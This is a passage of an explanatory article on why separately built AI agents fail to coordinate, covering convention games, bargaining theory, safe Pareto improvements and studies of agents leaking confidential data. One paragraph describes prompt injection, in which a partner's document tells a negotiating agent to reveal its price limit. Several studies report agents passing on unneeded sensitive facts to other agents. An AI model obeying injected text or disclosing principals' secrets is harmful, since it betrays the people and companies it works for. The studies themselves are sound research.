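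Hayler and colleagues report high failure rates in seven of the nine games for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 as text agents, but the rates in those seven range from 4% (two games out of 50) to 53% (Grok in Cat & Dog). On the other hand, each model was playing with a copy of itself, which should be easier than playing with another developer's model.

The code agents allow a cleaner comparison because each program contains a strategy for both roles. In Cat & Dog, programs written by five leading models averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles. The average fell to 2.41 when two programs written separately by the same model played the roles, and to −0.51 when the programs came from different models. The 2.41 average is based on only three pairs of programs per model. Still, the pattern fits the theory's prediction that programs coordinate well with themselves and badly with others.

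### Two cautious cars

One of the nine games, Narrow Tunnel, copies a real traffic problem. In a video from 2024 that Hayler and colleagues cite, two Waymo cars hesitate at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Waiting works with human drivers, who usually go ahead, but two cars that both wait get stuck. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes another video, in which two of the company's cars sit still at a junction while traffic builds up, until one turns right. The videos show that even cars from a single company need a way to decide which goes first. In the tunnel game, the text agents almost always passed, but code agents from different models failed 17% of the time.

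### Labels, wording and language

Other-play and off-belief learning ignore names by design, but people often use them to coordinate, as when two friends who lose each other in New York both think of the same famous meeting place. Language models can do this too, but not reliably.

Labels helped in a game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed. The first player holds a card numbered 1 or 2 and can reveal the number by choosing action A or C. Either pairing of cards with actions can earn 10 points, and a safe option earns 8. Most programs paired A with 1 and C with 2, matching alphabetical order to numerical order. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points when paired, more than agents that ignored labels could have guaranteed.

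The same habit failed in Cat & Dog. Many programs put the cat before the dog and "on" before "off", so they used a lit bulb for the cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they used an unlit bulb for the cat. Alphabetical order also changes with the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so an agent that read the German version of a website could use the opposite code from one that read the English version.

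To test how much wording matters, Hayler and colleagues changed the description of Cat & Dog without changing its payoffs. When the choice was between a red and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. In German, Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point.

They also told the agents that their partner was an identical copy, which should have helped any model that consistently treated the same signal as the natural one. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, as if it shared a convention with its copy, though it had none.

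Labels can also conflict with payoffs. In another game, one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and a big red arrow marked a different lever. Either was a sensible meeting point, but Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six of its runs while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, so the two would have failed to coordinate.

### A shared paragraph of instructions

Developers of language-model agents could agree on a learning rule written in ordinary words, which Hayler and colleagues call a coordination-friendly definition. Under their handwritten version, an agent should reject any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. To find such a convention, the agent asks whether an equivalent signal could replace the one in the plan, and whether players in the same position could swap roles. In Cat & Dog, "lit means cat" fails the first test because "lit means dog" would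 work equally well, but removing the wall passes.

With this text in their prompts, four models from four companies earned exactly 5 points in every combination in Cat & Dog, though each combination played only five games. Examples of good coordination from other games worked much less well. The results for text agents playing with copies of themselves were more mixed:

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast: failures without → with the text | GPT-5.2: failures without → with the text |
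|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions (ten rounds of a similar game) | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
| The same, with scrambled signals | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi (one best strategy) | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed (two equally good strategies) | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
| Brittle Bridge (collapses if two players stay on it) | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
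| Matrix Game (find a paying cell in a large grid) | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Permuted Levers (ten rounds with five equal levers) | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

Failures became rarer in six games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. However, these rates do not include the points agents gave up to avoid failure. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, partners can use the early rounds to establish a code and then earn 10 points a round. Without the text, Grok averaged 95.8 points out of 100. With it, Grok took the safe 5 points in every round, which eliminated its 4% failure rate but reduced its score to 50.

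In Brittle Bridge, one player must let the other cross first. The definition discourages arbitrary roles, so some pairs waited indefinitely for each other to step onto the bridge, much like the Waymo cars. The definition also undermined the alphabetical convention in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the average score for programs by different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, below the 8 points that the safe option can guarantee.

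Hayler and colleagues prefer excessive caution to confident failure, but which is better depends on the stakes. A safe default makes sense when a mismatch would cause a collision. However, two agents that place hundreds of orders with each other would lose a lot by never developing a shorthand. Off-belief learning has the same weakness, because an agent that treats its partner's past behaviour as random cannot build on a convention that emerged during play.

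The researchers also used an automated search to improve the definition. One model repeatedly rewrote it, and the search kept versions that raised the scores of separately written programs in Cat & Dog and Brittle Bridge. The selected version was about two thirds shorter than the handwritten one. Under it, agents should prefer actions that would be reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have, and avoid those that depend on the partner guessing one unstated reason. It helped Grok more than the handwritten definition did and modestly improved results when programs written by different models played together. Neither definition raised the scores of text agents in a small version of Hanabi.

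### Agreeing on the rule

Developers must also agree on the rule for choosing conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that agreeing on other-play is not always enough. In its example, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds, gaining 1 point if they match and losing 1 if they do not. They have an even chance of matching in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. Each plan is worth half a point on average over the two rounds, and other-play does not favour either. If one player follows the plan to repeat and the other follows the plan to switch, they lose half a point on average.

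Treutlein and colleagues therefore add a tie-breaking rule. Each developer trains several strategies, scores them with the same randomly generated function, and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that this is the best possible solution to the problem as other-play's inventors defined it. But the researchers consider it unsatisfactory, because developers who can agree on an arbitrary function have agreed on an arbitrary convention. They suggest allowing developers to share general ideas but not code, parameters or random numbers, and admit that the boundary between an idea and a detail is vague.

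That objection matters more for the theory than for companies. Few people would mind that a published list of tie-breaks was arbitrary if it kept two cars from blocking a street. Developers also have months to settle a rule, while their agents may have seconds, and one agreement can cover many encounters. Written definitions are easier to share than a training method, since any company can paste a paragraph into a prompt. But each model must then decide what counts as arbitrary, and the results for Brittle Bridge suggest that models apply the word too broadly.

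How much a company gains by adopting a rule alone depends on the task. In Cat & Dog, if Alice follows the rule and removes the wall, the pair earns 5 points as long as Bob reports what he sees. If Bob follows the rule but Alice signals instead, he can only decline to guess, which earns half a point. In the lever game, an agent that follows other-play pulls the 0.9 lever and earns nothing unless its partner does the same. Hayler and colleagues assume that developers will agree on one definition, but the rival standards for shopping agents suggest that this may be difficult.

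All these games also give both players the same reward, so neither cares which convention they adopt, but companies often will care. Treutlein and colleagues note that players in other games may prefer different solutions. "Take the earliest day that suits both" would please a supplier with a full warehouse, but a factory short of storage space might want the latest day. A rule for narrow streets could make one company's cars wait more often than another's. Each company would then have a reason to hold out for the rule that favours it, and the companies would end up bargaining over which rule is fair.

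## The case that conflicting interests prevent agreement

Two companies that each hold out for a favourable rule are in the same position as two companies haggling over a price. Researchers who start from bargaining theory consider this the main obstacle to coordination, because even agents that understand each other completely may fail to agree when every possible deal favours some of them over others. Stefan Torges applies this argument to AI in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Most of the argument applies equally to ordinary commercial deals, such as a sale of machine parts.

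### Two days, two favourites

The standard example is the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The delivery has the same structure if the factory prefers Thursday and the supplier prefers Tuesday. Each company gets 3 points for a delivery on its preferred day, 2 for a delivery on the other day, and 0 if the lorry and the loading bay are ready on different days.

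| | Lorry on Thursday | Lorry on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Bay on Thursday | Factory 3, supplier 2 | Both 0 |
| Bay on Tuesday | Both 0 | Factory 2, supplier 3 |

Either match is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its choice alone. But if the agents must choose at the same moment, nothing in the game favours one match over the other. There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random. If the factory's agent picks Thursday with probability p, the supplier's agent expects 2p points from Thursday and 3(1 − p) from Tuesday. These are equal when p = 3/5. By the same reasoning, the supplier's agent picks Tuesday with probability 3/5. The chance of a match is then:

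(3/5 × 2/5) + (2/5 × 3/5) = 12/25 = 48%

So the delivery fails 52% of the time, and each company averages 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 points. Either could get 2 points by giving way to a partner that insists, but if both give way they miss each other again. If both agents could see the same coin flip and used it to choose, they would match every time and each company would average 2.5 points.

Language models often do better than 1.2 points each when they play with copies of themselves. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that its partner was running the same model, and had both choose once without communicating. They scored the results so that 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of game. In Bach or Stravinsky, GPT-5.6 Luna scored somewhere between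 0.47 and 0.60. A score of 0.5 would be worth 3.7 points to the two companies together, compared with 2.4 from choosing at random and 5 at best. The small model Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in the same game, so its copies nearly always chose different options.

If a model has information that its partner is a copy, it can predict the partner's choice from its own. Separately built agents can't predict each other this way. Each may behave consistently, but their behaviours can conflict, as they did when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 interpreted the same light bulb in opposite ways.

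### Three contracts and three fair rules

If the agents can talk, they can toss a coin to choose the day. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) show that every impartial rule supports the coin toss in a symmetric game, where swapping the two sides leaves the possible payoffs unchanged. Asymmetric bargains are harder. Suppose the companies are choosing among three yearly contracts, with gains in thousands of euros, and both get nothing if the talks fail.

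| Gains (factory, supplier) | Total | Product | Gain of the worse-off side |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 2) | **11** | 18 | 2 |
| (6, 4) | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| (5, 4.5) | 9.5 | 22.5 | **4.5** |

Economists have defended a rule for each column. The utilitarian rule is to maximise the total, which means signing (9, 2). The egalitarian rule is to do the best for whichever side gains less, which means (5, 4.5). John Nash's solution from 1950 is to maximise

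(V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the two sides' payoffs and d₁ and d₂ are what they get if the talks fail. Here that means (6, 4). A fourth rule, by Kalai and Smorodinsky, compares each side's gain with the most it could have hoped for. It also leads to (6, 4), which gives the factory two thirds of its best result and the supplier eight ninths.

None of these four rules is simply a mistake, but each lacks at least one of the properties that Stastny and colleagues list as ones a fair rule should arguably have. An advantage of Nash's rule is that it does not depend on the units. If the supplier counted each of its points double, the Nash product would still be highest at (6, 4), but the egalitarian choice would move from (5, 4.5) to (6, 4). But when the available options improve, Nash's rule can leave one side worse off, which cannot happen under the egalitarian rule.

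Two developers could therefore build different but reasonable rules into their agents, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement. The factory's agent insists on (9, 2) because it creates the most value, the supplier's agent insists on (5, 4.5) because it is the most equal, and both companies end up with nothing. If the companies can pay each other, they could sign the contract worth 11, but they would still have to agree on how to divide the money.

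### Bargaining over how to bargain

Torges argues that neither good intentions nor skill would be enough to prevent such failures. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe but still came close to it. He thinks two problems would remain even for superintelligent negotiators.

Conflicting interests can prevent agreement in mixed-motive coordination. Suppose one AI system proposes a division of some territory, and war follows if the other refuses. A system known to accept anything better than war will receive only the worst such offers, so its developers or its training may give it a fixed policy of refusing unfair offers, even when they are better than war. If the two systems have different ideas of fairness, an offer that one considers generous can start a war. On a smaller scale, the supplier's agent might refuse anything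 below €900, the midpoint between the two price limits, while the buyer's agent considers €860 fair because the factory pays for unloading.

Agents may also fail to agree because their prior beliefs differ. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to something before it has evidence. Agents with private information must guess what the other side is hiding, and the standard theory assumes that they know each other's priors. Separately trained agents may have different priors, perhaps only because of the random starting values of their networks or the partners they trained with. Suppose the buyer's agent truthfully says that it will go to another supplier if the price exceeds €850. A supplier's agent that has mostly met bluffers will hold out for more and lose the sale, though its belief that the buyer was bluffing may have been reasonable given its experience.

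Trying to agree on a common rule before discussing any contract does not remove the conflict, because both agents can see whom each rule favours. The factory gets 9 under the utilitarian rule and 5 under the egalitarian one, so bargaining over the rule is the same as bargaining over the contract. Torges describes "incompatibility problems all the way down", since any procedure for choosing the rule would also favour one side.

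This argument shows that agreement is not guaranteed, not that it is unlikely. People face the same regress and still sign contracts, but they differ in what they consider fair. Torges cites experiments in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students usually ranged from 42% to 48%, but across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. He suggests that training could shape AI systems' norms much as upbringing shapes people's. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture, but he considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers might explain it.

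### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues tested normative disagreement with agents that learn by trial and error. In one repeated game, one agent gets 4 and the other gets 1 if both choose B, each gets 2 if both choose S, and neither gets anything if their choices differ. B is the utilitarian choice because it has the highest total, and S is the egalitarian choice because it pays both equally. In another game, the agents move around a grid collecting coins. They earn the most in total by always collecting certain coins together, but one of them benefits more from this. Under a rule that also values equality, the other agent may sometimes take a coin for itself.

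For comparison, the researchers used games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat but both do better if neither does. Independently trained agents typically cooperated in these games. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than jointly trained agents when both agents optimised the same rule, and much worse when they optimised different rules. In the coin game, some agents also punished a partner for cheating when it was in fact following another fair rule.

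The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable rules instead of one. When an agent detected that its partner was following a different rule, it drew again from its own set. In the repeated B-or-S game, pairs failed to coordinate only if their sets had no rule in common. However, a partner can easily exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts both the utilitarian rule and the more equal one will follow the more equal one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Each developer therefore has a reason to build an agent that accepts only one rule, and two such agents with different rules get nothing.

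These agents were simple, could not discuss their rules, and knew each other's rewards exactly. The experiment is good evidence that a disagreement about fairness can by itself prevent a deal, but it provides little evidence about how often language models would fail to resolve such a disagreement through discussion.

### When neither side knows the other's limit

Real negotiators rarely know each other's rewards. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that hidden price limits make some failures unavoidable. Their theorem has these assumptions:

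- A seller has one indivisible object, which is worth c to the seller and v to a possible buyer.
- Each side knows its own figure and treats the other's as a random draw. The draws are independent, every figure within each side's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides care only about their expected profit in money.
- Participation is voluntary, so neither side, knowing its own figure, may expect to lose by taking part.
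- Nobody subsidises the trade, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when v is greater than c, however many offers, messages or rounds the procedure allows. A referee could reproduce any procedure's equilibrium outcome by asking both sides for their figures and then making the moves that each would have made, so it is enough to study procedures in which both sides report honestly to a referee.

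A seller can gain by overstating its cost, c, and a buyer by understating what the good is worth to it, v. A referee could remove this incentive by charging the buyer c and paying the seller v, because then neither side's report would affect its own price. But each side would receive the whole gain from the trade, v − c, so honest reporting would cost the referee v − c on every trade.

Suppose v and c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If trade took place whenever v exceeded c, the expected gain would be:

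∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵛ (v − c) dc dv = ∫₀¹ v²/2 dv = 1/6

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest subsidy that would make this possible is also 1/6, so paying for honesty would cost as much as the trade is worth. Without a subsidy, the best procedure leads to trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. This happens with probability ½ × (3/4)² = 9/32, and the average gain is then 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/64, about 84% of what is possible. About 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but they are the least valuable ones.

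A simple procedure achieves this result. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. With limits scaled to run from 0 to 1, a seller with limit c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 in equilibrium, and a buyer with limit v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. Suppose a factory and its supplier know only that the other's limit lies between €0 and €2,000. The supplier, whose limit is €800, asks for €1,033, and the factory, whose limit is €1,000, offers €833. They do not trade, although a delivery would have created €200 of value.

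Each agent exaggerated by the amount that served its principal best, so cleverer agents would not avoid the loss. Better information about the market would prevent it. If both sides knew that the limits lay between €700 and €1,100, the supplier would ask for €867, the factory would offer €933, and they would trade at €900.

Fully efficient trade is often possible without the theorem's assumption about profit in money, according to *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015). The theorem also guarantees only that some value is lost, and the loss may be small. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) puts it at no more than half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The theorem also assumes that neither side can prove its cost or value, as lecture notes from Ohio State University make explicit. Software agents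 might be able to prove theirs, for instance through programs that read each other. Encrypting the figures during the comparison would not be enough, because an agent could still enter a false one.

### Agreeing early, mediators and repeated dealings

Torges thinks agents may be reasonable enough to discuss which properties a fair rule should have and accept a rule that both find acceptable, but sees no guarantee that training will favour such reasoning. Each of the four rules lacks some desirable property, so the discussion could narrow the choice without settling it.

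He thinks the developers have a better chance than their agents, because the developers do not yet know which rule will favour them. A company whose agents will sometimes buy and sometimes sell has little reason to insist on a rule that favours buyers. The Ohio State notes contain a mathematical parallel, in which each side starts out owning half of the object. In the example with figures between 0 and 1, this removes the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite found. Both sides report a value, and whoever reports the higher value pays a third of it for the other's half. Neither side knows when reporting whether it will buy or sell, so the temptations to overstate and to understate cancel out.

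A mediator could toss the coin in Bach or Stravinsky, provided that both sides accept the mediator. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes one that is fairly easy to accept, because in a two-player game, handing it a choice never leaves a player worse off than making the same choice directly. But if the obstacle is hidden price limits, a mediator without money to spend faces the same constraint as the two sides do alone. A mediator that wants a profit makes things worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that the most profitable broker would allow a trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2, which reduces the total gain, including the broker's share, from 9/64 to 1/12.

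Companies that deal with each other every week can take turns, with one delivery on Thursday and the next on Tuesday, and average 2.5 points each. But Torges points out that repetition also gives each side a reason to be stubborn. If the factory refuses a Tuesday delivery, it loses 2 points that week. If the supplier then gives way for good, every delivery comes on a Thursday, and the factory earns one point more every second week than it would by taking turns. It recovers its loss after four weeks and is ahead after six. The supplier can make the same calculation, and while both hold out there are no deliveries.

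### Making failure less costly

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for ways to make a breakdown less harmful, rather than ways to get the two sides to agree on what is fair. In its example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or hold back, and can send an army or only the country's leader. Each country does better by sending an army whatever the other does, so both commissions will send one, and if both also demand the desert, there is a war.

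The two parliaments cannot predict how their commissions will bargain. But they can agree to instruct them to leave the armies at home, and to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The payoffs to the countries are:

| What the commissions decide | With armies | Under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
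| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

To the commissions, the new choice has the same structure as the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions will therefore decide the same way, and that they never pick an option that is worse whatever the other side does. If so, the change leaves neither country worse off, and both gain a lot where there would have been a war, without anyone having to decide who deserves the desert. This is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves every principal at least as well off however the agents would have bargained. Each country's instructions must apply only if the other gives matching ones, because otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

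Similarly, the factory and the supplier might agree that the supplier will send a small emergency batch of parts if the price talks fail, but that both agents will bargain as if failure meant no delivery.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, looked for such improvements in randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each of seven sizes. Improvements were much more common, and larger, when the players could also commit to paying each other. But payments generally made it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt. The companies, for example, would have to settle the size and price of the emergency batch, and each would want terms that favour it. They would still have to bargain, but with less at stake, because failing to agree would only leave them where they started.

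It is also unclear when each side would want to take part. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent may demand more once failure would do little harm, so its partner needs some assurance that the agent's demands will stay the same. Hasty commitments could also rule out an improvement, for instance if two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before seeing what the other has done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes that agents keep their original demands but renegotiate if these are incompatible. Under certain conditions, each agent prefers to do this, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. However, each agent must be able to verify how the others' programs would have behaved in other circumstances.

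### A week of haggling between Claudes

Language-model agents have already bargained over real goods. In a small market, agents representing 69 Anthropic employees closed 186 deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the company ran four versions of this market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees exchanged goods based only on the deals from one of the all-Opus markets.

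The agents had opposing interests over every price but still reached many agreements. The conflict had more effect on who gained than on whether they agreed. For the same item, an Opus agent obtained $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Telling an agent to haggle aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions.

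Conditions were favourable to agreement. The participants were colleagues, the sums were small, and an agent that failed with one partner could try another. All the agents were versions of Claude, so the results do not show what happens when developers build in different ideas of fairness. It is also unclear how many worthwhile trades failed. The employees listed more than 500 items, but an unsold item may have been worth more to its owner than to anyone else. To measure the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite predicted, researchers would have to compare the lowest price each owner would truly have accepted with the highest that any colleague would have paid.

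## The case that agents cannot safely share what they know

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, trades are lost because each side hides its price limit, and planning for two agents is hard partly because neither sees what the other sees. Pooling information would ease both problems, so researchers in privacy and security see confidentiality as the decisive obstacle. Principals often have good reasons to forbid disclosure, and they cannot yet trust an agent to judge what to reveal.

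Pooling information would not remove every failure. Yao and colleagues' agents did only slightly better once each knew the other's project. But those projects lacked the legal or contractual protection that companies' data often has.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Two principles in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limit what agents can share. Purpose limitation bars a company from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected the data. Data minimisation allows it to process only the personal data that the purpose requires. If the supplier has no lorry on Wednesday because the driver has a hospital appointment, its agent can tell the factory that Wednesday is impossible, but the factory does not need the reason. The GDPR covers only data about people, so it does not protect the factory's price limit.

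Competition law restricts the sharing of commercial plans. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition, and competitors can break it just by telling each other their planned prices. The factory and its supplier do not compete, so their agents may discuss the price of a pallet. But if two rival suppliers let their agents pool schedules to fill half-empty lorries, each might learn who the other's customers are and how much capacity it has. A supplier's agent could also pass one factory's production plans to a competing factory that buys the same part.

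The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company whose agent explains its pricing rules to anyone who asks may therefore lose legal protection for them. Lawyers face a similar risk. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, point out that one unauthorised disclosure can end the privilege that protects a client's communications.

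Receiving information is risky too. A language model reads its principal's instructions and its partner's messages as a single stream of text and cannot reliably keep the two apart. A document from the supplier might contain a sentence telling the buyer's agent to reveal its price limit, and the agent might obey. Even an honest supplier's agent could pass on a file in which someone else had planted such a sentence. An agent with secrets is therefore safest when it reads little from outside, but it then cannot coordinate with other agents.

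### Who may tell whom, and on what terms

Under these rules, whether a fact may be shared depends partly on who receives it. A patient's diagnosis may go to a doctor but not to an advertiser. Helen Nissenbaum's theory, set out in her 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, defines privacy as information flowing as the norms of its original setting allow. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists five parameters of a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes.

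Nissenbaum was concerned with information about people, but the same five parameters help with company secrets. Here they are for three facts in the delivery example:

| | The factory's free days | The factory runs out on Saturday | A large customer has cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Buyer's agent | Buyer's agent | Supplier's agent |
| Recipient | Supplier's agent | Supplier's agent | Buyer's agent |
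| Subject | The factory | The factory | The customer and the supplier |
| Type | Schedule | Stock level | Another company's order |
| Condition | For arranging this delivery | For setting priority, not the price | The customer expects its orders to stay confidential |
| Appropriate? | Yes | Only if the supplier keeps to the condition | No |

Changing one parameter can change the answer. The supplier's agent may well tell its own warehouse about the cancellation. The Saturday deadline is the hardest of the three, because the buyer's agent can state the condition but cannot check whether the supplier's pricing software follows it.

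Even if an agent applied the theory perfectly, people would still disagree about the norms. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to judge messages that agents had drafted. Two people who judged the same message agreed 78% of the time on whether it leaked something sensitive.

### What agents tell their colleagues

El Yagoubi and colleagues had agents carry out 1,000 tasks in health care, finance, law and corporate administration, such as booking a patient's follow-up appointment. For each task, two experts decided which facts the agents needed. In the median task, the agents had access to 29 sensitive facts and needed three of them. Each of five models did every task first as a single agent and then as a pair, with one agent delegating work to the other.

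The pairs' final answers leaked an unneeded fact in 27.2% of runs, but their messages to each other did so in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, the leak appeared only inside the system, not in the final answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's messages leaked least often, in 28.1% of runs, and Mistral Large's most often, in 96.2%. Most of the leaks the researchers classified were paraphrases, such as a remark that a patient is being treated for diabetes, so software that searches for account numbers or diagnostic codes would miss them.

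Both agents in a pair worked for the same organisation, and an agent might share more with a colleague than with a stranger. The models also date from 2024. The results are still worrying for separately built agents, because a message between two companies' agents has already left the sender's company by the time anyone checks the final answer.

Half of the scenarios included attacks, but these made little difference. Messages leaked information in 69.3% of runs with no attack, 70.6% with a weak attacker (who controls only material that the agents read) and 66.3% with a strong one (who controls part of the system). El Yagoubi and colleagues partly attribute the high overall rate to attacks, because a smaller test without them found leaks in only 28% to 35% of runs. Their own breakdown contradicts this explanation, because it shows that the agents in the main test mostly volunteered the information.

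### Secrets that a deal depends on

An agent can book a medical appointment without revealing the diagnosis. Withholding private information is harder in a negotiation, because that information often explains an agent's demands. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) presents 200 negotiations built around this difficulty. In each, three to seven agents have up to ten rounds to accept one proposal, and they can message the whole group or only some members.

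In one scenario, a public commissioner knows that a planned data centre will raise electricity demand by 15%, but a confidentiality agreement forbids mentioning it. The commissioner therefore needs a large, fast expansion of renewable power but cannot say why. The commissioner's agent, running on GPT-5, told a power company's agent that a "new mega project" was coming. The factory's Saturday deadline would put the buyer's agent in the same position.

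GPT-5 read each transcript afterwards and judged whether an outsider could infer each secret. Hints counted as partial leaks. The researchers ran the negotiations once without telling the agents which facts were private and once with an explicit list and a warning not to disclose them:

| Model | Secrets leaked without the list | Secrets leaked with the list | Leaked in full despite the list |
|---|---|---|---|
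| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

The abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate despite explicit instructions, but that is the rate without them.

Instructions reduced leaks only modestly, and most of the remaining leaks were hints. It is unclear how many of these hints were mistakes. Each scenario has a solution that the agents could find if they knew all the secrets, and *PiSAs* (2026), which introduces another privacy test, says *MAGPIE* is designed so that withholding information blocks agreement. It also says *MAGPIE* attaches a penalty to each secret without specifying who may receive it. A human negotiator who says "we are under some time pressure" may be revealing just enough to get a deal, but the test would record a partial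 leak.

### Following a bad example

Whether an agent keeps information private may also depend on how others behave. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated 25 days on a social network for AI agents. Each of the 2,533 agents had a profile of its fictional owner, with about 97 entries on matters such as health, debts and employment. The agents ran on three GPT-5 models and wrote about 111,000 posts and replies in 124 forums, without being told to reveal anything.

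The agents leaked private information in only about 2% of what they wrote. But they leaked it in 12.8% of replies that followed a leak, compared with 1.6% of replies that followed a clean one. Priyanshu and colleagues call this contagion and conclude that seeing others disclose private information makes an agent about eight times as likely to do so.

Variation between forums could also explain much of the eightfold difference, even if no agent influenced another. Leak rates ranged from under 2% in forums about technical subjects to over 16% in the one where agents introduced themselves. A leaking reply is likely to come from a forum with a high leak rate, where the next reply is more likely to leak anyway. Comparing replies within each forum would separate the effect of the forum from any influence between agents.

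The researchers also placed single agents on a frozen copy of the network, sometimes after adding popular posts in which agents chatted about their owners. An instruction to keep the owner's information private cut the number of posts and replies that leaked it from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o. How well agents obey such an instruction therefore depends heavily on the model.

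### Harmless answers that add up

Several answers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together, so checking each message on its own is not enough. Suppose the supplier's scheduling agent tells a haulier that the lorry on route 7 is free for the rest of the month. Its customer-service agent tells the same haulier that route 7 serves only the Miller plant. Neither answer is confidential, but anyone who has both can infer that Miller has stopped ordering.

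Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this with 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold one table of data. In one, the first table matches customer numbers to names, the second lists purchases and the third lists insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three agents learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. The attacker can infer that John is probably worried about his heart and has not told his insurer.

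The same questioning can serve a harmless purpose, such as finding duplicate claims, so the researchers measured both how often agents prevented a harmful inference and how often a harmless one succeeded. They compared three defences. In the simplest, each agent reasons step by step about the question it receives. In the second, it also estimates what the questioner already knows and might be trying to find out. In the third, all the agents share their records of past questions and vote, and a single objection blocks the answer.

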